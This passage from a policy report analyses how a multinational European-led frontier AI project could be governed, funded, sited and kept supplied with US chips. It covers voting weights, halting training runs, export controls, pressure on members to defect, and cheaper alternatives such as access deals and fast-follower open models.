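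The governments also wanted different aircraft. France needed one that could land on an aircraft carrier and carry nuclear weapons, and Germany needed neither capability. In June 2026 they gave up on the joint fighter, eight years after the two companies had agreed to work together. The first demonstrator was once due to fly that year.

France now plans its own fighter for 2040. Dassault's chief executive says he could develop it for well under €50 billion, according to Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026). The partners are still cooperating on the combat cloud. Germany will decide its next step in the first quarter of 2027, and its options include a project led by Airbus and joining the rival fighter programme.

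Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blamed the companies. He also said that people had initially cared too much about the "ideological superstructure" and too little about organisation and contracts, according to UA.News. That second criticism applies to the governments, which had approved the structure and never settled what the aircraft was for.

#### The British-Italian-Japanese fighter

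Britain, Italy and Japan announced the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in December 2022 and a year later signed a treaty creating one government agency to order the aircraft. In 2025 the industrial partners set up one company, Edgewing, to design it, with each country's partners owning a third. The three governments allocated the headquarters and top jobs as a package. Both headquarters are in Britain, the agency's first chief executive was Japanese, and the company's was Italian.

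The programme was still running in November 2026, with the aircraft due in service in 2035, but was under strain. Early that year, Italy's defence ministry estimated its share of development costs at €18.6 billion, about three times its 2021 estimate. The Italian defence minister has accused Britain of holding back technology. Defense News reports that the head of the French air force, who has a competing aircraft to promote, told his parliament that "it's not all roses" among the three partners. Pistorius noted that the three partners had spent years negotiating their contracts and that letting Germany in could reopen them.

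GCAP has not yet produced an aircraft, so it is too early to call its structure a success. Its members also started with more similar needs. But its arrangement of a single company with a single customer has so far survived the kind of arguments that ended FCAS.

The disagreement over the purpose of FCAS is the more worrying precedent for an AI project. Leicht wants a secure supplier for governments, the Centre for Future Generations wants more trustworthy AI, and the founders of the European Future AI Initiative want open science. Governments could sign up to "sovereign AI" with different goals like these in mind and discover that they disagree after buying the chips.

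### Choosing and removing the leaders

Leicht would approach the founders first, since researchers decide whether to join largely by who is in charge. He would choose people who have good research judgement, have built large organisations and can talk to governments. He would also spread them across the participating nationalities, which is hard to combine with choosing them on merit alone. With seven founders and 29 countries in the core coalition, most countries would have no founder.

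The European Future AI Initiative has asked a committee of scientists, serving as individuals and not as representatives of their countries, to help choose its leadership. Members of the joint project could do the same, then have their governments vote on a single shortlist. Petropoulos and colleagues would let their executive director appoint and dismiss the other directors, which would stop governments from bargaining over each post.

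They would also let the governments' board replace the executive director, but that power might be hard to use. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The founders of the joint project would have recruited most of its staff personally. Governments would have more leverage than OpenAI's board did, because they would control the money, but they could still lose a large part of the team if they dismissed the director. Fixed terms would help, since declining to renew a contract would cause much less disruption.

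Leicht's czars would be senior politicians or officials, each with a strong team like the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. They would explain the project to their governments, warn the founders when they were about to cross a political red line, and warn governments when they were slowing the work down. Leicht would keep them out of technical operations so that they could not turn the project into an ordinary government programme. But 29 czars with 20 staff each would mean 580 people, or almost one for every five employees of the project, and the founders would spend much of their time in meetings. EU countries would do better to share one office in the project, run by the Commission or a rotating group of member states.

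### What needs a vote

Petropoulos and colleagues would have the board decide only on the executive director, the terms of membership, new members, and large increases in the scale of research or in the release of models. The director would decide everything else and report every quarter. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a supermajority.

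They do not specify what share of the votes a decision would need, which matters as much as each member's voting weight. At the International Monetary Fund, the most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block them with its share of about 16.5 per cent.

Decisions on how much members pay would probably need to be unanimous, because parliaments control budgets. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2012 that the country's liability to the euro area's rescue fund could not rise above €190 billion without the German representative's consent, and it would presumably want the same protection for an AI project. Members could therefore agree a ceiling on contributions at the start and decide by majority vote how to spend the money below it.

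If votes were proportional to payments under the GDP key, the EU would have 84 per cent of them in the core coalition. Canada and Australia would pay $82 billion for votes that could never change a result. The table shows an alternative that treats the EU as one member and divides half of the votes equally among members and half in proportion to payments.

| Share (%) | Full coalition: payments | Full coalition: votes | Core coalition: payments | Core coalition: votes |
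|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 60 | 38 | 84 | 58 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 14 | – | – |
| Japan | 11 | 14 | – | – |
| Canada | 6 | 11 | 9 | 21 |
| South Korea | 6 | 11 | – | – |
| Australia | 6 | 11 | 8 | 21 |

With a two-thirds threshold, the EU would need the support of either Canada or Australia to pass anything in the core coalition, so neither could block it alone. In the full coalition, the EU would need three partners, and the others could not act without it. German taxpayers might question why the EU should get 58 per cent of the core coalition's votes for 84 per cent of the money, but Canada and Australia would have little reason to join otherwise.

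The EU's 27 governments would have to agree their position before each vote, which might take longer than the vote. If they voted separately and votes were proportional to payments, Germany and France would together hold just over a third of the votes in the core coalition and could block any decision needing a two-thirds majority. If half the votes were instead split equally among members, a country the size of Malta would pay 0.1 per cent of the bill and have 1.8 per cent of the votes.

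### Where the sites go

The members would have to choose locations for a headquarters, research offices and data centres. The headquarters attracts the most competition, although its location matters least to the work. In 2017, 19 cities bid to host the European Medicines Agency, which had to leave London. Amsterdam beat Milan when the EU drew lots to break a tie, and Italy fought the result in court until 2022. GCAP, the British, Italian and Japanese fighter jet programme, avoided such a contest by deciding the location and the top jobs together.

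Leicht disagrees with Abecassis and colleagues about how widely to spread the research offices. Leicht would spread staff over several cities, because researchers want to choose where they live and because no single government could then shut the project down. Abecassis and colleagues want fewer core facilities than members, so that each has a critical mass of talent. An office in each of the core's 29 countries would average about 110 people, too few to train a frontier model. Four offices would have nearly 800 people each, which might meet both sides' aims.

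Petropoulos and colleagues propose a better arrangement for countries that get no office. Sensitive work would stay in one secure centre, while universities and companies across Europe would run less sensitive research programmes, each lasting five to seven years. This would spread some money and prestige without splitting the main team. Governments would notice, though, that these programmes were a small part of a $500 billion project.

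Data centres are easier to place, because training doesn't depend on who lives nearby. Abecassis and colleagues think computing sites can be spread out with some loss of performance, and a few large ones in different countries would limit how much computing any one host could switch off.

### Who may use the models

The project could give members access in two ways. It could run the model on its own chips and let members send requests to it, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Or it could give each member a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to run on its own machines. A country with its own copy cannot lose access, and guaranteed access is the reason for building the model. But anyone who steals one copy has the whole model, so with 32 copies the model would be only as safe as its least careful holder.

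Petropoulos and colleagues would base access to each model on how dangerous it is. They would publish the weights of the early models for anyone to use. Once models could help significantly with cyberattacks or biological weapons, only vetted companies would get the weights, under licence and in return for funding. The most dangerous models would stay on the project's own machines.

This is a reasonable approach to safety, but it gives members the least independence when the models are most valuable. A project at the frontier would reach the last stage with its first competitive model, since the best American models already carry such risks. Abecassis and colleagues leave the choice to the founders. They argue that withholding a model from everyone would be harder for a group of countries with different interests than for a single country.

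Germany was able to hold up a British-led sale of jointly built Eurofighter jets to Saudi Arabia for about five years, until January 2024, because each partner could refuse exports. The treaty for an AI project would therefore need to forbid host governments from applying export controls to other members. It would also be sensible to keep complete copies of each model in at least three member countries, under the project's own guards, so that a dispute with one host would not cut any member off from the models.

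The joint organisation would need separate rules for companies. Petropoulos and colleagues would refuse firms with worrying ties to untrusted governments, even firms based in a member country. Abecassis and colleagues point out that AI developers rely more on trade secrets than on patents. A company from a member country that learned the training methods could use them after its government had left the organisation, and a licence would be hard to enforce.

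### Clearance, audit and the power to stop

The more damage a model could do, the more governments would want to check the people who build it. Europe has no common security clearance. Each country vets its own citizens, which often takes months, and longer for people who have lived abroad, as most of the people Leicht wants to recruit have. Some researchers at American companies are citizens of countries, such as China, whose nationals no member would clear.

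Vetting still needs to be strict. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the Urenco project and took home centrifuge designs that helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons. An employee with access to model weights could commit a comparable theft with a small drive.

The project could hire people quickly after a basic background check, let them work on published methods and small experiments, and give them access to weights and the largest training runs only after full vetting. Members would have to accept each other's clearances. Staged access would slow the first year, but the project would have little of its own worth stealing then.

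Auditors would also slow the organisation down, depending on what they audit. Petropoulos and colleagues complain that public bodies often account for every small expense while nobody checks whether the programme as a whole made sense. They want the Mission Alignment Board, one of their two expert boards, to audit strategy and publish part of the results without interference from management. Airbus is governed by a similar compromise. In 2013 the French, German and Spanish governments gave up their say over its business decisions and limited their combined stake to 28 per cent, but France and Germany kept special rights over its most sensitive defence businesses.

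#### Stopping a training run

A developer might want to halt training because a model behaves unexpectedly or turns out to be too dangerous for the security in place. Leicht's czars could raise the alarm, but he gives them no power to act. Petropoulos and colleagues would have the project write a safety framework that ties security measures to specific capabilities, building on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted voluntarily. The Scaling and Deployment Board, made up of independent experts, would audit how well the project followed it, but could only advise. The governments' board is too slow for a decision that may have to be made overnight.

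The cost of a mistaken halt is tolerable. At the American prices used earlier, owning and running 5.5 gigawatts costs about $130 million a day. If a run used half of the chips and they sat idle for three days, the project would waste less than $200 million, and it could use some of the idle chips for other experiments. So the director of security could reasonably be allowed to stop any run for three days without asking anyone. The expert board could extend the halt to a month, and only the governments could extend it further or overrule the experts.

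Individual governments should not have the power to halt a run. One of them could use a halt to win a data centre or to calm voters before an election, and with 29 members, at least one would nearly always have an election coming up. A government that was seriously worried could ask the expert board to look into the run within a day.

The EU would have a particular conflict of interest, because the Commission enforces the AI Act, which sets safety duties for developers of the most capable models. If the Commission also voted on the project's board, it would be regulating its own investment. Testing by a body outside the project would help, and Britain's AI Security Institute would be an obvious candidate as long as Britain stayed out.

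Oversight could also make recruitment easier. Abecassis and colleagues think many leading researchers distrust the secrecy of private developers and would join a project with public safeguards. That is plausible for some, but nobody has tested whether safeguards would attract them despite the salaries on offer in California. Petropoulos and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance which capabilities would trigger tighter controls, such as security clearance for all staff or an extra vote before release. Those rules would be much easier to write before members disagreed about releasing a particular model.

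## Keeping members in and chips flowing

Even with its money, treaty and directors in place, the project could fail if members left or if the United States stopped selling it chips and the AI agents that would write much of its early code. US officials who wanted to stop the project could delay its chips while offering one of its members a better deal to leave.

### Who gets the chips

American companies, mainly Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, design nearly all the advanced AI chips a Western developer could buy, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. The main alternative is Huawei in China, but the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that anyone using Huawei's AI chips risked breaking American export rules.

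American buyers also get most of the chips. Epoch AI traced the chips through customs records, which is possible because companies in Taiwan package almost all of them. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's October estimate that the United States has acquired 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent. China's share of the chips is larger, at 18 per cent, but many of them are less powerful. The American lead is growing. According to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the United States took 60 to 63 per cent of each year's new compute between 2022 and 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

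The rest of the world, including the Gulf states, Taiwan and South-East Asia, shares the remaining 18 per cent, so the full coalition's share must be smaller. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that the EU had under 5 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, and found no major known concentration of AI chips in Italy or South Korea.

The project's chip order would be so large that the US government would certainly notice it. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes Epoch AI's list of more than 60 very large sites that were running or under construction in July 2026. Together they have the computing power of about 12 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. That is 27 per cent of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. A Blackwell chip does the work of roughly two and a half H100s, so Leicht's three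 million would equal about a sixth of the total. The share would be smaller by the time the chips arrived, because the total is growing quickly.

### American export rules

The United States currently lets its allies buy these chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that it says is meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the main target is Chinese companies, and data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips.

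Their suppliers need a licence only if a data centre will provide a company from China, or from another country under an American arms embargo, with more compute than about 300 Blackwell chips supply. The limit applies to the combined compute of linked sites, which would probably include all of the project's. Companies with a Chinese parent count too, so Volvo Cars in Sweden, which belongs to China's Geely, could trigger the licence requirement by renting enough compute. The project could comply by screening its customers.

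Exporters already needed licences to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains, and the new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of the coalition's larger members is on the list, but the US government could add one quickly. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how the government can add countries, and how officials can require a licence just by telling a supplier that a shipment is too risky. The rule took effect the day the government published it, and companies could comment only afterwards.

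Buying the chips through another country would not avoid American export controls. The United States claims authority over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule keeps that worldwide reach. European companies that designed their own chips would still depend on American permission to have them made. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that factories abroad now need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Designers from most coalition countries can qualify, but Israeli designers cannot obtain authorised status, even though Israel is a close American ally.

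Washington has already shown that it might treat EU members differently from one another. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have let ten EU countries buy chips freely but limited sales to the other 17, including Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November rule formally abolished it.

### Access to coding agents

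Leicht thinks getting American coding agents will be the hardest part of the project's early recruitment. Either the developer or the US government can refuse. He notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building rival frontier models. He hopes OpenAI might sell to the project in order to look friendlier than Anthropic. He also suggests offering to run the agents on the project's own chips, so that the developer would earn revenue without using its scarce compute.

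The US government could still end any such contract overnight, as it did with access to Fable 5 in June. The project could protect itself by signing with two suppliers and by keeping a weaker, open model on its own machines, where nobody could switch it off. Its best protection would be to build its own coding agent before any other product. It would then need American agents less each year, but its need for American chips would keep growing, so chips are the greater risk over four years.

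### The coercion shield

Leicht proposes that the coalition protect its chip supply with a threat, which he calls the "coercion shield". If the United States cut off that supply, members would withhold things that American chip companies cannot do without: the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only ASML makes, certain raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips.

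Leicht expects the threat to work mainly through Nvidia, which would lose sales if its suppliers could not make enough chips and would therefore lobby Washington to leave the project alone. The coalition would be asking the government only to let an American company keep selling. He thinks officials who expected the project to fail would rather tolerate it than risk their own chip supply.

He calls this a highly risky bet, partly because the coalition would be using its best leverage on the project instead of securing access to American models. He also warns that Washington might sell chips to China while refusing them to its allies. American officials worry that a ban would push China to make its own chips, but they have much less reason to worry that Europe would do the same.

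#### Who would be hurt first

ASML and the project would suffer long before American developers did. ASML sells its EUV machines mainly to TSMC and to Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Their factories would keep running on the machines they already have, so American companies probably wouldn't run short of chips for a year or more. In the meantime, the project would have no new chips, and ASML would lose the income at once. Its EUV machines brought in about €8 billion in 2024, and compensating ASML for a year's lost sales would cost the other members about 2 per cent of the project's price.

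The coalition could do faster damage by withdrawing ASML's engineers and spare parts, because its machines need constant maintenance. But this would shut down production at TSMC, which also makes the project's chips, and punish Taiwan for an American decision. Washington could also retaliate, since ASML makes a key part of the machines' light source in San Diego.

Withholding memory would take effect much sooner. South Korean companies make about four-fifths of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. But South Korea is outside the core coalition, and chips made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025, so its government would be risking its most important industry on behalf of a European-led project.

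#### Would the governments carry it out?

The Dutch government decides whether ASML can export its machines, and it has usually sided with Washington. In 2019, after American pressure, it did not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan followed the United States in restricting sales of older chip-making equipment.

A later dispute shows how quickly a Dutch government can back down. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, European carmakers warned that they would have to stop production, and the government suspended its order after seven weeks. American retaliation would threaten many other industries as well as carmaking.

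The Netherlands would not have to act alone. Since December 2023, EU law has allowed the bloc to answer economic coercion with measures that can include export restrictions, and no single government can veto them. But in July 2025, after preparing tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, the EU instead accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its exports to the US, partly because it feared losing American support for Ukraine.

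Japan's record is also discouraging. It restricted exports of three chip-making chemicals to South Korea in July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean factories kept running, and their government paid local companies to develop substitutes. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, after relations improved. EUV machines would be much harder to replace than chemicals, so the Dutch could probably achieve more than Japan did by restricting exports.

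China offers the best evidence that such threats can work. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for exports of certain rare-earth metals and magnets. Some carmakers had to stop production within weeks, and by July the United States had lifted its restrictions on selling chip-design software to China. Unlike China, the core coalition has no product whose absence would hurt almost immediately, and no single government that could accept losses for its exporters.

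The shield would therefore probably protect the project from a casual or accidental cut-off, but much less from a determined one. It would also weaken as the project succeeded. Leicht expects American intelligence agencies to press for a ban once they start to worry about the project's models. By then the project would be in its third or fourth year and buying most of its chips. Ordering chips earlier would help only if the sites were ready to receive them.

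#### Nvidia as an ally

Leicht wrote in June 2026, when Nvidia was unusually influential in Washington. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push* (2026) describes how the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, led a campaign to sell more chips to China and spoke to officials several times a day. The campaign succeeded despite national security objections.

Nvidia has since lost its chief lobbyist. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November after revelations about a relationship that members of Congress said raised security concerns, according to ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*. The Straits Times' *Who are the winners and losers from the Jensen Huang affair* calls his political connections irreplaceable. Business Today's *Jensen Huang is gone* cites a Bloomberg report that the company's influence had depended heavily on his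 relationships with Trump and other policymakers. The Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China and the licences that allowed them, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.

Nvidia might still argue for the project, since selling to allies is easier to defend than selling to China. But it would lose little if Washington banned the sale. The project would spend about $50 billion a year on Nvidia hardware, and while chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell the same ones to American companies. It would have a strong reason to help only if its own suppliers were threatened, which depends on whether the Dutch and South Korean governments would act.

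### Separate offers

Washington could weaken the coalition without touching its chips if even one government accepted an offer in return for leaving. Such offers could cost the United States little, because an exemption from export controls costs it almost nothing and American companies would pay for any data centres they promised to build. Leicht also expects pressure on trade and security. Each departure would make the next more likely, because the remaining members would have to pay more. If France left the core coalition, the others' bills would rise by 15 per cent.

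Australia, a member of that core, has already left a joint project for an American offer. In 2016 it chose a French company to design and build 12 submarines, at a price that rose to about A$90 billion. It cancelled the contract in September 2021 because the United States and Britain had offered it nuclear-powered submarines, a technology the United States had previously shared only with Britain. Australia paid the French company about A$830 million in compensation, which brought its total spending on the programme to A$3.4 billion, less than 4 per cent of the full price.

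Leicht leaves Britain, Japan and South Korea out of the core coalition partly because of the risk of such offers. He thinks Britain is the ally most likely to meet American security standards, and so the most likely to get a generous offer. Japan and South Korea depend on American protection and host about 54,000 and 28,500 American troops respectively. Both have promised large investments in the United States in return for lower tariffs. All three countries signed technology agreements with Washington in autumn 2025.

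Such agreements are not secure either. The United States suspended its agreement with Britain within three months because of disputes over issues such as food standards and digital taxes. Leicht cites Canada as evidence that relations with Washington can worsen quickly, so the three countries might reconsider.

#### A worked example

Suppose a country has agreed to pay $40 billion over four years, roughly what Canada or Australia would pay in the core coalition. After two years it has paid half. Its finance ministry thinks the project has an even chance of success. Success would give the country secure access to a frontier model, which it values at $40 billion, and an 8 per cent stake in a company worth $500 billion, which is another $40 billion. Failure would leave it with nothing. Washington then offers it a package worth $25 billion to leave the project.

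The average benefit of staying is half of $80 billion, or $40 billion. If the country still has to pay the remaining $20 billion, staying is worth a net $20 billion. The money it has already spent doesn't affect the choice, because it is gone either way. The value of leaving depends on whether the country keeps the shares it has paid for. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how the rules change the choice.

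| Rules | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Smallest offer that would tempt the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays yearly, keeps its shares | 20 | 35 | 10 |
| Pays yearly, forfeits its shares | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Paid everything in advance, keeps its shares | 40 | 45 | 20 |
| Paid everything in advance, forfeits its shares | 40 | 25 | 40 |

The country stays only if it has paid in advance and would also lose its shares by leaving. The United States would then have to offer more than $40 billion to draw it away.

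A threat has the same effect as a larger offer. If staying brought American tariffs that cost the country $20 billion, it would leave even under the strictest rules. It would also leave if its ministry thought the project had only a one-in-four chance of success, because staying would then be worth $20 billion. The rules would protect the project much better against a tempting offer than against disappointing models. Doubts about American promises help to hold the coalition together. If the ministry saw a one-in-five chance that Washington would break its promise, the offer would be worth only $20 billion.

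### Rules that make leaving expensive

Leicht wants members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form they could not take back if they left. Money is the easiest to commit. Members could pay their full contributions into a joint fund on the first day, which would add 1.9 per cent of GDP to the core coalition's debt at once instead of over four years. The fund would earn interest on what it had not yet spent, which would cover much of the extra borrowing cost. If the EU borrowed its 84 per cent share jointly, no EU government could stop paying by leaving the project, because repayment would go through the EU budget. Only Canada and Australia would then need separate arrangements.

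Payment in advance is more reliable than a legal ban on leaving. Members of ITER, the fusion project, could not withdraw for the first ten years, and a member that leaves after that still owes its share of the construction cost. The United States remained a member, but in the 2008 budget Congress gave ITER only about $11 million of the $160 million that the administration had requested.

Leicht would limit how soon governments could withdraw their equity, so a country that left early would lose its investment, just as start-up employees lose their shares if they resign too early. He would also charge latecomers a higher price. Countries that leave and want to return should pay that price too, because otherwise a member could drop out during a difficult year and come back once the project had succeeded.

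Equipment is harder to secure. A member that hosted one gigawatt of compute would have about $50 billion of the project's property on its territory, more than the whole contribution of either Canada or Australia. The treaty would need to let the project remove its chips if the host left, and members would be wise not to put too much of the compute in any one country.

#### Britain and Galileo

Members could also end a country's access to the models if it left the project. Britain's loss of secure access to Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, is a good test of that rule. Anyone with a modern phone can use Galileo's open signal. Governments also have an encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, which is harder to jam and meant for armed forces and emergency services.

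Britain had put about £1.2 billion into Galileo, and a British company built the navigation equipment for most of the early satellites. During the Brexit negotiations in 2018, the European Commission said that British companies could no longer work on Galileo's encrypted service and that Britain would lose its guaranteed access. As a member, Britain had helped write the rules that now excluded it. It considered building its own system at an estimated cost of £3–5 billion and set aside £92 million to study the idea, but gave up in 2020. It did not recover its investment in Galileo.

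The EU was therefore willing to exclude a close ally that had helped to pay for the system, which makes the same threat more believable for an AI project. But the threat did not keep Britain in the EU, and few voters had heard of the encrypted service when they voted to leave in 2016. Britain also had an alternative, because its armed forces could use the American GPS military signal. A country that left the AI project would probably have an American alternative too, since access to American models would be an obvious part of any offer. Losing the project's models would be a serious penalty only if the government expected the United States to cut off its access again.

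### Elections, data centres and the $80 billion

Nearly every member would hold a national election during the project's four years. France, Italy and Poland are due to vote in 2027, and France and Italy together would owe $116 billion of the core coalition's bill. A new government that had opposed the project would have strong reason to seriously consider an American offer.

Governments could reduce this risk by winning the opposition's support before signing. Australia's submarine agreement with the United States and Britain survived a change of government in 2022, partly because the Labor opposition had backed it as soon as it became public. Leicht expects AI to become less popular as it affects jobs and people misuse it. Some voters would oppose the project because they do not want anyone to build more powerful models.

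Local opposition can stop a data centre even when a national government supports it. The council of the Dutch town of Zeewolde approved a very large Meta data centre in December 2021. A party that opposed the plan won the town's election three months later, and Meta cancelled the project that summer. In Ireland, where data centres used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024, the grid operator has largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin.

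If governments spread the $80 billion that Leicht sets aside for voters evenly across the core coalition, each person would get about $150 over four years, too little for most people to notice. The money could achieve much more around the data centres. If host regions received a tenth of it, an area of 500,000 people with a one-gigawatt data centre would get about $2,900 per person. The rest could go towards electricity bills where the data centres raised local prices. The project would use only about 1 per cent of the core coalition's electricity, so most of the effect on prices would be local.

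Money for people who lose their jobs is harder to plan. The project would not sell addictive consumer products or push for rapid automation, so Leicht hopes that voters will blame American companies for the damage AI does. But if governments steered companies towards the project's models, a bank that replaced its staff with AI would be using the governments' own product, and voters would blame the governments.

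Who pays the compensation also affects whether members stay. If national governments paid it, voters would keep receiving the money after their country left. If it came from the project's common budget, a government that accepted an American offer would have to explain to its host regions why their payments had stopped.

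## What the alternatives would cost and deliver

Even if the members stayed together and the chips kept arriving, governments would have to consider cheaper alternatives. They could bargain for access to American models, fund a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier or other kinds of AI research, invest in industrial uses of AI, or stay out of frontier development for safety reasons. They could also combine several of these, and most combinations would cost far less than $500 billion.

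### Access deals

Leicht calls access deals the allies' "best shot". Under these deals, allies would offer American developers sites, power and customers in return for a promise that they could keep buying the best models.

American developers need power and sites for data centres, and the allies have both. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centres will draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. By another estimate they cite, the United States added the equivalent of only about 50 gigawatts of steady generating capacity between 2000 and 2023. Several American states that used to welcome data centres are now considering bills to block them. The Gulf states approve projects quickly, but sites in Finland or Canada look more attractive since March 2026, when Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

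Hosting data centres should cost governments little. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections and not to subsidise an industry that is already lucrative. Hosting becomes expensive when countries compete by offering tax breaks. India's 20-year tax holiday could be worth more than $500 million to a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, hosting 5.5 gigawatts, the size of the joint project, would cost governments about $28 billion in lost tax.

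A host government can tax a data centre, inspect it and require its owner to work with local companies, but it does not control the models that run there. A local copy of a model soon becomes outdated unless the model's owner keeps updating it. The June order covered foreign nationals everywhere, so hosting an American data centre would not have kept Fable 5 available to Canadians. A useful deal would therefore need the US government's agreement as well as the company's.

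Washington might also ask for something in return. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains that includes the EU, Japan and South Korea. According to the draft, countries cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters, which reported the draft in August, could not establish whether the department would send it. If Washington applied that rule to a joint AI developer, governments would have to choose between it and Pax Silica.

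#### What a broken promise would cost

Suppose again that the best models would add 1 per cent to the core coalition's GDP, or $269 billion a year, and that older models would add four-fifths as much. A 19-day cut-off like the one in June would then cost about $3 billion, and about 180 such cut-offs would cost as much as the project. A year-long cut-off would cost $54 billion.

This estimate covers only lost output, not the case that worries Leicht most, in which a country cannot defend itself because a rival has a much better model. But the estimate shows that access deals are the better choice if cut-offs are short or rare and older models stay on sale during them.

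#### An American-led project

Allies could instead ask to join an American project. Belfield proposed a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the big technology companies would train frontier models together. He compared it with private projects and a purely American one on seven criteria. He ranked it first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility.

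Belfield expects such a project to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If it cost $500 billion and allies paid a quarter, their share would be $125 billion. He expects the US government to consult them but make the final decisions itself.

Two of his own examples show the risk. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, and the United States denied them the weapon afterwards. In the F-35 fighter programme, a country's rights depend partly on how much it paid. The United States removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, although Turkey had invested more than $1 billion.

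In 2024, Belfield thought Washington would want allies to share the cost. American developers have since raised enormous sums privately, so the allies' electricity and sites are probably worth more to Washington than their money. Belfield considered a project without the United States "second-best", but he thought the possibility of one could help allies get better terms. A credible plan for Leicht's project might therefore have some value even if nobody built it.

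### Fast followers and open models

A fast follower stays a few months behind the frontier at much lower cost. It can copy methods once others have shown they work, and train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Many followers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these "open-weight" models and run them privately.

Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so at that pace 8 points is closer to seven months of progress.

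Other measurements also give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong analyzing 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single number doesn't show which capabilities are behind.

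#### Is being a few months behind good enough?

Models near the frontier seem to be good enough for many purposes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that the Chinese open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. They say nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that caused such alarm in January 2025. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a guest commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that models near the frontier are enough for most work in manufacturing, health care and shipping, but not for some military uses.

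Leicht thinks this misses the point because a follower fails exactly when a country needs it. If American models stay on sale, he argues, countries can buy them and don't need a follower. If Washington blocks foreign access to them, a follower cannot distil them or even see what they can do, so it falls further behind. Meanwhile, American developers would use their best coding agents internally to improve their models faster.

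Leicht's argument is strongest for a long and complete lockdown, and weaker for the cut-offs that have happened so far, which were short and affected only the newest models. During a short cut-off, a follower would give a government a decent model that nobody could switch off. He accepts that followers reduce American leverage a little and suit work with confidential data, and he would encourage them through ordinary economic policy.

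So far, dangerous skills have also spread quickly. The June order was about hacking, and by the end of October Epoch AI had used GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, to turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000. This is easier than finding new flaws, because the fixes show where the flaws are.

The published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones could still be too low. They count only the closed models that outsiders can test, and American developers may keep better models to themselves. If they hold models back for longer, as Leicht expects, the true gap will grow without appearing in the estimates.

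#### The price of a follower

Using existing open models costs only the computing time to run them. But the best ones are Chinese, and many governments would not trust them in sensitive systems. Their developers could also stop publishing new versions, though they could not take back those already released.

The public laboratory that Juijn and colleagues designed would cost about $50 billion over four years, a tenth of the project's price. That is a reasonable guide to the cost of a follower owned by the coalition. Mistral has spent less but has stayed further from the frontier.

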